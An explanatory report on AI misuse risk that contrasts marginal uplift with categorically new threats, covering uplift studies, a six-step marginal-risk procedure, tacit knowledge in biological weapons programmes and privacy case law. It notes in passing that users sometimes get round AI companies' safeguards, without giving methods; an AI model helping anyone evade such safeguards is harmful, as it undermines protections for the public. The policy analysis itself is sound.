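# Marginal and categorical risk: when AI makes existing knowledge easier to misuse, and when it creates a new kind of threat

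## What the distinction means

Artificial intelligence (AI) can add to the danger of deliberate harm in two ways. It can make a harm that people already know how to cause somewhat easier, cheaper or more frequent, or it can make possible a harm that nobody could cause before. AI companies and governments rely on this distinction when they decide how closely to guard a model, but researchers disagree about how far it can support such decisions. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI system adds any danger if it only repeats what a good library already holds.

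Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years before starting the company AMI Labs, comes close to answering no. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference that large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text) are like the printing press, because in his view they spread knowledge and do not generate it. The sceptics in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) make the narrower point that chatbots present information already available on the internet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, applies similar reasoning to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It holds that such a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates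 capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

How much more accessible AI makes existing knowledge depends on the user. An expert who can already find and understand the relevant books may gain nothing from a chatbot trained on them, while a novice who would never have found or understood them may gain a good deal.

The comparison also assumes that the system can offer only what is already in the library, which is no longer true of the strongest models. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step,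 and that independent mathematicians then confirmed it with several proof-checkers. A theorem about numbers harms nobody, so the proof is not evidence of danger, but it does refute the general argument that language models can add nothing because they only pass on what people have already written.

### The basic terms

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review that the British government published, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Marginal risk, in their glossary, is the extent to which releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk" over what existing models and other technologies already pose. The adverb matters. To find the marginal risk of a model, an analyst has to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the model is available, and take the difference:

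marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

The baseline is the world without the model. That world might have web search but no modern AI, or it might include every rival company's model. A system that looks dangerous against the first baseline can look harmless against the second.

Uplift is the measured improvement in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it. In an uplift study, researchers give a task to people who have the AI system and compare their performance with a baseline such as internet access without AI. Uplift is only one input to marginal risk. Researchers may show that novices complete a task twice as often with AI and still not know how many people want to misuse the skill, what else stands in their way, or how much damage a success would do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) similarly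 criticizes the leading AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do, when capabilities are only the source of the risk.

Absolute risk is the total risk, regardless of how much any one system added. Older industries mostly work with totals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An aircraft maker cannot meet such a limit by showing that its aircraft are no riskier than its rivals'. The relative approach also has precedents. European transport regulators apply the principle that a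 new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, and the paper likens AI developers' use of marginal risk to this principle.

These terms all concern amounts, while "categorical change" means a change in kind, where a harm, method or attacker appears that has no real precedent. This report uses "categorical" for convenience; researchers more often describe such threats as new, unprecedented or qualitatively different. Ziosi and colleagues, for instance, write that the most capable AI systems amplify existing risks and also bring "qualitatively novel challenges", and OpenAI draws a similar line between its High and Critical capability levels.

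### Old threats, new threats and wider access

The idea predates ChatGPT. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) forecast that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. The report derived these changes from general properties of AI systems, and that reasoning is more useful than the list of changes itself.

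Existing threats expand when AI systems are cheap to run and easy to copy. Once a trained system can do a task for less than a human worker would charge, more people can afford attacks that depend on that task. Attackers who could already afford them can mount more of them and target victims who previously weren't worth the effort. The report's example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a personal message, often posing as a friend or colleague, to extract money or sensitive information. A convincing attack takes skilled labour, because somebody has to choose the victim, study the victim's contacts and write something plausible. If part of that work were automated, the report argued, the attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. The report also expected some people to become more willing to attack, since AI can put distance between attackers and victims and make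 attackers harder to trace.

Some new threats depend on AI doing what few or no humans could do. Most people cannot imitate another person's voice convincingly, but speech synthesis was already beginning to do so in 2018. No team of people could steer each drone in a large swarm by hand. Other new threats exploit weaknesses that AI systems have and humans do not. For example, a self-driving car may misread a stop sign after small changes to the image that a human driver would hardly notice. Such an attack is possible only because the defenders use AI.

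The change in "typical character" that Brundage and colleagues described is a shift in what most attacks are like. They expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute, and to exploit flaws in AI systems more often. Attackers have usually had to choose between quality and quantity. Generic phishing takes little effort but almost always fails, and spear phishing works better but takes far more effort per victim. AI eases that trade-off, which may change what an ordinary attack looks like even if each technique in it is old.

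The scheme was a forecast about the following five years or so, argued from general properties rather than measurements, and its boundaries are soft. Brundage and colleagues count *mass* spear phishing as an expansion of an existing threat, although they also describe it as infeasible at the time. They count voice imitation as a new threat, although fraud by impersonation is ancient and a few gifted mimics could always imitate voices. Whether a threat counts as new depends partly on how broadly one describes it. Voice imitation is old if described as fraud by impersonation, but new if described as anyone being able to speak in anyone's voice. It is a new method of causing old harms, mostly stolen money and false beliefs.

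In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink drew a related contrast between two kinds of tool. He argued that language models mainly make existing knowledge and capabilities accessible to more people. Biological design tools, his term for tools that learn from biological data and help to design proteins and other biological agents, would mainly increase the worst harm that anyone could cause, and would do so first for sophisticated groups. With both kinds of tool, he argued, more people could cause that greater harm.

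Sandbrink meant the grid to illustrate what might happen without safeguards, and he called the risks largely speculative. He also thought the line between the tools could shift, since design tools might one day lower barriers too and language models might become the best design tools. The field has since moved in that direction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, covers language models, models of proteins and genomes, AI agents and automated laboratories together. It also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Sandbrink's two effects remain distinct even when one product has both.

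His contrast does not quite match the one between old and new threats. Wider access is clearly an expansion in Brundage and colleagues' sense. A higher ceiling may come from something unprecedented, or it may be a larger version of a centuries-old harm, in which case only the severity is new.

### Two confusions about "marginal"

In everyday English, a marginal risk is a slight one. In the technical sense, it is the risk a model adds, which can be tiny or enormous, much as marginal cost in economics is the cost of making one more of a product. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, defined as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Some readers thought the paper claimed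 that the risk was low. One objected that a company that had just lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief was unlikely to agree. The researchers had to explain that they were making a comparison, not calling the risk itself low, and that they too wanted people to assess it in advance.

The other confusion is about what the term covers. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes marginal risk as the "new and unique risks" that emerging technologies introduce, then defines the marginal risks of AI in cybersecurity as novel threats that AI either introduces or amplifies. This definition includes wholly new attacks and also, a little awkwardly, extra help with old ones. The survey deals mostly with the old ones. For attacks on computer systems, it examines how far AI already assists with each of the seven steps in a standard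 model of a cyberattack, which could easily miss an attack that doesn't follow those steps.

Still, Guo and colleagues are right to include new threats in marginal risk. If marginal risk is the difference between a world with the model and a world without it, then it includes any harm that exists only in the world with the model. "Marginal" and "categorical" are therefore not opposites. A categorical change contrasts with an expansion of an existing threat, and either may bring a large or a small marginal risk. Calling a danger "only marginal, not categorical" confuses its size with its kind.

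### An invented example

The difference is easier to see with the risk models built by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI. These models multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The product is the expected harm, which is the average damage per year over a very long run.

Suppose 100 ill-intentioned people or groups are capable of attempting some harm. Each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and a success does 50 units of damage. The table gives the expected harm in this baseline and after three changes, each made to the baseline separately.

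| What AI changes | Calculation | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 50 | 1 |
| The chance of success doubles | 100 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 50 | 2 |
| Ten times as many actors are capable | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 50 | 10 |
| A wholly new attack becomes possible, with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year and 9,000 units of damage | 1 + (0.001 × 9,000) | 10 |

In the third row, more people attempt the same harm with the same modest chance of success, and the marginal risk is 9 units a year. In the last row, a new kind of attack becomes possible, and the marginal risk is also 9 units a year. Whether a threat is new and how much risk it adds are therefore separate questions. If the new attack did only 500 units of damage, it would add half a unit a year, less than AI adds by doubling the success rate of the old one.

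The third row is based on the generous assumption that the 900 newcomers are as likely to succeed as the original 100. If they succeeded only a tenth as often, they would add 0.9 units instead of 9. This is why so much of the argument about wider access depends on what novices can complete.

The factors also multiply. If AI makes ten times as many actors capable and also raises the damage from a success tenfold, to 500 units, the expected harm rises to 100, whereas either change alone would bring it to 10. This combination is the worst corner of Sandbrink's grid. An analyst who assessed the two tools separately and added both increases to the baseline of 1 would get only 19.

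Two worlds can have equal expected harm but very different histories. Over a thousand years, the world with ten times as many actors would have about 200 successful attacks of 50 units each. The world with the new attack would have about 20 of those and, on average, one disaster of 9,000 units. Both come to 10,000 units. Whether they are equally bad depends on whether a society can recover from losing 9,000 units at once, which the average doesn't measure.

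In practice, the two kinds of risk differ in what people can learn before the worst happens. At the baseline, someone attempts the old attack about once a year and nearly always fails, so investigators regularly have failures to study. If the number of capable actors rises tenfold, there will be about ten attempts a year, and the increase will be easy to notice.

The new attack has no such record. If its true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of ten years without an attack is about 99%. If its true chance is 1 in 100, that probability is still about 90%. A decade without an attack therefore barely helps analysts tell which is correct, even though the new attack adds 9 units of expected harm a year in the first case and 90 in the second. They have to rely on judgement. Murray and colleagues do so openly. Because historical data are scarce, they ask experts for a most likely value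 and a range for each factor, then run simulations to carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate.

Nobody has experience defending against the new attack either. The old attack's 2% success rate already reflects whatever police, engineers and other defenders have learned from earlier attempts. Existing defences might work quite well against the new attack, or not at all, so the 1-in-1,000 figure depends partly on a guess about how effective they would be.

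## The case for counting only what AI adds

An AI company that withholds a model can prevent only the harm that the model would have added. Suppose some kind of attack does 100 units of damage a year without the model and 101 with it. Withholding the model prevents 1 unit of damage a year, but also loses whatever good the model would have done. A defence that stops a tenth of all such attacks prevents about 10 units, whatever tools the attackers use. Someone who looked only at the total of 101 might well choose to withhold the model when the defence would prevent more harm.

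That is the main reason to judge AI by its marginal risk. Another reason is consistency. Textbooks, search engines and photo-editing software all help some wrongdoers, and few people would ban them for it. If a chatbot gives a criminal exactly the help that an encyclopedia gives, anyone who wants to restrict only the chatbot should explain why. Both arguments require someone to work out how much help AI adds to what is already available.

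In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues turned this reasoning into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They wrote it for open-weight models, but the steps would work for almost any AI system. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also used the idea of marginal risk that year.

### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues used the procedure to score earlier studies of misuse. One was Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing, which is a good example because the harm is familiar and mostly financial.

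The analyst starts with *threat identification*, which means specifying what the misuse is, how it would happen, who would attempt it and with what resources. Hazell, for example, specifies a low-skilled scammer who plans the campaign and has a language model write the personal-looking emails. These details affect the result because a state agency with fluent writers gains less from a language model than a scammer does who can barely write the victim's language.

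The *existing risk* is the harm that phishing does without open-weight models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much damage spear phishing does to society as a whole. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether a given increase would be trivial or serious.

The analyst looks at the *existing defences* that protect people. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, and they can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. Hazell mentioned some defences briefly but said little about how well they work.

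The analyst then looks for *evidence of marginal risk*, which requires a baseline. The baseline might be the world as it is, or a world in which the developer offers the same model only through its own website, with restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues warn that users sometimes get round a company's safeguards, so the analyst should check how well those safeguards work before assuming that a closed model is safer. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in Hazell's paper, because it did not examine whether open models would help scammers get past existing filters.

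*Ease of defence* comes next, because defenders respond to new threats. Suppose, for illustration, that a scammer sends 1,000 messages, filters stop 95%, and 2% of the people who receive the rest fall for the scam, leaving one victim. If AI lets the scammer send 10,000 equally good messages for the same effort, there will be ten victims. If the filters then improve until they stop 99.5%, the number falls back to one. Hazell discussed AI-based defences and how governments might regulate the models, but not whether existing protection was strong enough.

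The last step is to state the *uncertainty and assumptions*. For phishing, Kapoor and colleagues asked whether the analysis assumed that existing defences would fail, and whether it considered that scammers might already be able to write such messages cheaply without AI. Hazell's paper examined neither assumption.

The scoring seems a little too narrow in one place. Kapoor and colleagues looked for evidence that open models help scammers get past filters, but in the example above the number of victims rose tenfold while the filters worked exactly as well as before. Evidence that open models help scammers send more messages, or more persuasive ones, should count too, because either can do more damage without any new way around the defences.

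More recent experience gives some support to the doubters. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years, and that attackers have not "completely revolutionized their operations" with them. He also argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization it chooses by traditional means. But phishing could have become much more common or more successful without a complete revolution in how attackers operate.

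### What the earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies in this way, one for each type of misuse commonly associated with open models. They found the analysis incomplete in six. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The studies had different gaps. In a 2023 paper on disinformation, Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not count the cost of distributing it, which includes maintaining convincing social media accounts. Kapoor and colleagues thought distribution was likely to cost much more than writing. If so, a propagandist would save little even if the text were free. Seger and colleagues discussed malicious software in broad terms without saying who would use it. In biology, Gopal and colleagues identified a clear threat from untrained individuals, but did not compare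 what a model offered them with what they could find on the internet.

This also helps explain why the debate had been so bitter. Researchers had examined different steps under different assumptions, but were arguing as though they had assessed the same thing. Two researchers could both be correct when one showed that a model gives accurate answers about dangerous biology and the other showed that those answers were already online.

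Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete study was not necessarily a flawed one. They wrote that the six studies, on their own, were "insufficient evidence to demonstrate increased marginal societal risk". That is a much weaker claim than saying the risk was low, because an incomplete analysis is not evidence of either high or low risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also made their own preliminary assessments of two cases and reached opposite conclusions. In the first, on automated tools for finding software flaws, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers had long had other tools for the job, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models.

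The other concerned fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, but open models made it far easier for non-experts to produce images of a specific person. Many of the models could run on an ordinary phone or laptop, and there were already victims. Using the same six steps, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable even though the threat was not new, and they saw no easy defence.

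The procedure has limits, which its designers listed. It doesn't weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, so it can't determine on its own whether a company should release one. It also covers only known types of misuse and leaves out what they called "unknown unknowns". For an unprecedented threat, an analyst would have nothing to write under existing risk and perhaps little under existing defences.

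### Written knowledge and practical skill

Many people who favour this method also think that a lack of written knowledge is rarely what prevents attacks, especially biological ones. Kapoor and colleagues suggest in a footnote that access to information may not be a major barrier and that stronger interventions may be possible at later stages of an attack. The method does not depend on this view, because someone could follow all six steps and conclude that in some field a lack of written knowledge is what holds attackers back.

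Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, makes the fullest case for this view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her argument relies on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people gain by experience and that is hard to learn from written instructions. A laboratory protocol records only what its writers could put into words, and they may not know about some of the habits that make their experiments work.

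Her main example is a Soviet biological weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive protocols to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant had professional staff, state funding and the best documents available, but still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original designers came to work beside them, and even then they needed three years of experiments to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, expertise and local conditions. The final product differed from the original design.

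Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that somebody could eventually write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who pass it on by working side by side, often without noticing. Some belongs to teams, and tends to disappear when a team breaks up because no member held all of it. Some lies in how an organization arranges work and learns from mistakes. A secret weapons programme will struggle to build up any of this, because the precautions that hide it from the police also keep its members from learning from one another.

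She adds that turning a dangerous organism into a weapon also requires producing it in quantity, keeping it stable and finding a way to spread it. Each stage calls for different expertise and brings new chances of failure. A study showing that AI helps design an organism may therefore provide little evidence about whether an attack would succeed. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarized, Ouagrham-Gormley said that analysts often misjudge biological weapons because they assume the main difficulty is obtaining scarce materials, as it is for nuclear weapons, when it is actually acquiring know-how.

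Since the 1980s, she writes, people have predicted that a series of new technologies, including DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI, would "de-skill" biological weapons so that untrained people could make them. In her reading of past weapons programmes and more recent scientific projects, access to technology was never the main obstacle.

This is good evidence that a new tool does not by itself make expertise unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about what AI will do, because the earlier technologies were instruments and techniques that could not answer a beginner's questions. The Soviet case also involved making a weapon for a state arsenal. A small group with more modest aims would face some of the same difficulties, but perhaps not all of them or to the same degree.

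*AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also plays down what AI adds, but for a different reason. Batalis found that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, because the basic information is already easy to get. American high-school students genetically engineer bacteria in class. More than 75,000 people, from school age upwards, have taken part in an international competition to build biological systems. Free videos and online courses explain laboratory techniques in plain language. Experienced scientists can work from the published literature without a chatbot's help.

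The two accounts conflict slightly. If novices can already cause biological harm, tacit knowledge cannot be an absolute barrier, and the fact that students learn to engineer bacteria in a classroom suggests that some skills have become easier to acquire. But Batalis uses "harm" to cover far more than a working weapon, and she too says that a lack of hands-on experience could stop a novice from succeeding.

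In line with the marginal argument, Batalis warns that focusing policy on AI alone may distract governments from gaps in biosecurity that exist anyway. She favours safeguards at several points, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and controls on certain physical materials. These measures work equally well whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a library.

### What researchers believed in 2024

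*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, including Kapoor and Bommasani) reviewed the published evidence at the end of 2024. It concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time "do not pose an immediate risk", and that the evidence did not support the popular concern about them.

The evidence on how much AI adds came from only four studies. In the earliest, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers found the results alarming, but they had no comparison group with ordinary internet access. The research organization RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a larger test with 50 biology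 PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and again found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not fully publish its methods. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

Peppin and colleagues noted that such results could not rule out a risk from later models. Studies with small samples can also miss a real effect. Suppose 50 people attempt a task with AI and 50 without, and AI doubles the true success rate from 10% to 20%. A standard statistical test would miss the improvement about seven times in ten, and the study could then report "no significant uplift".

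The review's other point has held up better. Information is an early link in a long chain that also includes materials, equipment, laboratory skill and release. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment connecting better information from a language model to success at the later links. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They therefore asked researchers to study the whole chain.

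### Where the comparison can mislead

A comparison can go out of date as new models are released. Batalis said that she based her explainer on the tools of autumn 2023. The review by Peppin and colleagues is two years old. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers, in their own reports, and the risk teams at government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

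The low rating for software flaws has held up worst. Kapoor and colleagues made it in February 2024, when the evidence consisted of doubtful advertisements on the dark web and demonstrations in which chatbots spotted a known mistake in a short piece of code. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* now states that capable models can assist with or automate security work that once required specialized teams. Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions behind their rating, so readers can check whether they still hold. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

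So a defender of the method can reply that an out-of-date comparison should be redone. That is a fair answer for a model that its developer can still restrict. It is a weaker answer for an open-weight model because, as the same paper stresses, nobody can recall the weights after release. People can also keep adapting the model to new purposes, so an assessment made at release has to hold for whatever they later do with it.

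Readers can also easily take "no evidence of added risk" to mean "safe", even when the researchers have warned against it. The 2024 paper partly shares this problem. Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to fund research, and say they can consider further interventions once the uncertainty has fallen and if the marginal risk proves large enough. In practice, that order puts the burden of proof on those who want to act, and developers may release models that they cannot take back while the research goes on.

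After scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that governments should instead build layers of defence before anyone shows beyond doubt that AI can help make a biological weapon, and above all before somebody demonstrates it in an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* similarly warns that waiting for definitive evidence may also be risky.

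The best reply is that acting without evidence can also do harm. Restrictions on open models hurt the researchers who study them, the small companies that build on them and the public, which benefits from competition. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that several biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were costly and ineffective because officials had exaggerated the threat. Some measures, such as better spam filters and checks on DNA orders, are worth having even if AI adds no risk, so governments can fund them without first measuring a model's marginal risk. The dispute is sharpest over measures that make sense only if AI adds a lot of risk, such as keeping a powerful model closed.

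Perhaps the most serious objection is that the comparison can miss the help a chatbot gives beyond supplying facts. An analyst who finds the same facts on a public website may conclude that the chatbot added nothing, even though a user of the website has to find the right page, choose between sources that disagree and combine them into a plan. Batalis acknowledged in 2023 that a chatbot can take over much of this work, and that a beginner who uses one need not know the scientific terms to search for. A chatbot can also respond when something goes wrong, which no website does. The early experiments allowed for some of this help, since participants used chatbots, but the researchers judged what they wrote and did not test whether anyone could carry it out.

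Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this objection. She argues that AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice can contain critical errors that only an expert would notice. Even perfect advice would not give a beginner the manual skill that comes from practice.

Progress in AI has weakened the point about errors. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) report in *Biosecurity Strategy* that models now outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. If a model's advice is usually better than an expert's, a beginner has less need to judge it. The point about hands-on skill still holds, because a high score on a troubleshooting test doesn't show that a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

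The Soviet example can support either side. The protocols failed, so documents were not enough, but the visiting designers succeeded, so people who understood the process could pass on much of what was missing. A model that answers questions and diagnoses failures falls somewhere between a protocol and a visiting designer. The more the designers taught by explaining rather than by working at the same bench, the closer a model comes to replacing them, but Ouagrham-Gormley's account does not separate the two. We can learn more from trials in which novices do real laboratory work with and without AI.

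### What the framework's leading proponents hold now

The researchers most closely associated with the marginal-risk framework expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out these views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, and they have not used the marginal-risk framework to argue that it is harmless or that its progress will stall.

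They disagree with people who think that capability alone will decide what happens. In their view, the pace at which AI changes society depends more on how fast people and organizations can change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, they argue, but clinical trials would still take years, so the useful question is how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet, "normal" technologies that still transformed the world.

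The tacit-knowledge argument has the same structure, with an attacker in place of the drug company. A model may supply an excellent design, but the attacker must still find materials, learn skills and keep a group together. The comparison holds only partly, because regulators, professional rules and slow committees restrict a hospital far more than a criminal. They may also slow down defenders. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a hospital's software, while the hospital needs the money and staff to install the repair on every machine. Saxe is more hopeful because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly.

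Kapoor and colleagues now favour a broad portfolio of safeguards, in which making AI systems behave as intended is only one part. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it, to become central, and consider it the most neglected defence today. The 2024 framework also covered defences, but the pressing task then was to find out whether open models added risk. If capable models will be widely available anyway, much of the protection has to come from outside the models, and that work cannot wait until researchers have measured what each model adds. On that practical point, their position is closer to Guerra's than the 2024 advice to policymakers was.

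## The case that easier access can amount to a new threat

Some researchers think that a large enough fall in the cost, time or skill an attack requires creates a new kind of threat, rather than more of the same danger, even if every fact involved was already public. Their two main arguments are that putting scattered facts together is itself a scarce skill, and that the world has been safe largely because few people have both the ability and the wish to do mass harm.

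### Joining scattered facts

Suppose a plan consists of twelve facts, each in a different public document, among thousands of documents that are irrelevant or wrong. The plan is not public in any useful sense until somebody has put the facts together.

Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, a pandemic preparedness non-profit. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get all the information synthesized and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success. His argument depends on that probable failure, because a chatbot that helps someone who would otherwise have given up lets that person do something they could not do before.

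The article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, gives a harmless example. The writer looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. A chatbot could explain the individual terms, but turning the results into anything useful would still have taken exhausting effort. A model that only explains public information therefore leaves much of the barrier to using it in place.

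For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), testers put the same questions about unconventional weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and lost no accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key source of risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and compile it in a form that a non-expert could understand. It also wrote that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to make a weapon.

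The testers chose the questions themselves, so they already knew what to ask. A model mostly saves such people time, and saving a few hours is hardly a new kind of threat. The test could not show what happens when somebody who would never have thought of the questions spends weeks talking with a model.

*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, an undated forum post, treats capability as a cost, whereas much of the debate treats it as something a person either has or lacks. In the post's framing, the fact that information was already public means only that the cost of assembling it was finite, and that cost could still have been far more than most people would ever pay.

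### What the Supreme Court decided about compiled records

American judges faced a similar question about privacy in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a journalists' organization had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company was dominated by organized crime, according to a state crime commission. The FBI kept such records on more than 24 million people. The journalists wanted only information already on the public record, such as arrests and convictions, which courts usually document. An appeals court thought Medico had at best a minimal privacy interest in such facts.

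The Supreme Court disagreed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "a vast difference" between a computerized summary in one place and the records someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country. The government's lawyers called what Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity". Stevens added that a compilation can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". Götting makes much the same point about chatbots.

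The comparison has limits. The Court was interpreting a Freedom of Information Act exemption that lets the government withhold law-enforcement records to protect privacy, and in a footnote it distinguished that question from privacy claims under the Constitution or in private lawsuits. The ruling therefore gives no authority for restricting a chatbot. The balance of interests was also unusual. The justices thought releasing Medico's rap sheet would do almost nothing to serve the Act's purpose of informing the public about its government's conduct. By contrast, much of a chatbot's usefulness to students, doctors and nearly everyone else comes from its ability to pull scattered facts together.

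A more basic difference is that disclosure is itself the harm in a privacy case. The injury is complete once a stranger has read the rap sheet, whereas someone who reads a dangerous plan still has to carry it out and may fail. But in both settings, the fact that every piece was public does not show that the compilation adds nothing.

The Court also used the word "categorical", but it was describing a rule for a whole class of records and did not mean that compiled records were an unprecedented threat. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* explains that such a rule lets officials withhold a certain type of information regardless of the individual circumstances. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but disliked the rule. He asked what would happen if a rap sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had committed tax fraud five years earlier.

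A later privacy case shows more clearly how a change in cost can become a change in kind. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators had used a GPS device to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. A team of officers could have seen everything the device recorded by following the car on the road. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated that doing this covertly for 28 days with five vehicles would cost $184,800. Using a GPS device would cost $240, about 1/770 as much.

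Yet the high cost of tracking people had protected their privacy, an idea that Bankston and Soltani take from the law professor Harry Surden. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Jones* that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". At the time of the ruling the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many targets in person, at five agents each, would have required 15,000 agents, and the bureau employed 13,785 in 2013. Cheap tracking thus made possible more surveillance than the whole bureau could have carried out before.

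*Jones* is more useful as an illustration than as legal precedent. All nine justices agreed that there had been a search, but the majority reached that conclusion because investigators had physically attached a device to the car. Five justices, in separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking could itself violate privacy.

### Ability and motive

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, focuses more on the people who might use documents than on the documents themselves. He starts from a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave some 25 years earlier, that new technologies could empower "extreme individuals". Amodei argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, so the danger from single individuals stays fairly low as long as only a small number of highly trained people have the ability.

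Amodei suspects that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions are rare. One was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI will give a specialist's ability to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", who until now have lacked the skill or discipline to act on their wishes.

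Easier access could matter so much because it could give the ability to do great harm to people who already want to do it. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 1 million have the ability and 100 have the motive. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, so most populations of this size contain no such person. If AI gives everyone the ability, the number rises to 100. Even if only a tenth of the people with the motive manage to use AI this way, 10 people would have both, a hundred times the original expected number.

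A negative correlation makes the change larger and harder to foresee. Suppose the specialists are a tenth as likely as people in general to want to do the harm. The expected number of dangerous people is then 0.01 before AI and still 100 after everyone gains the ability. An analyst who extrapolated from the specialists' behavior would predict only 10.

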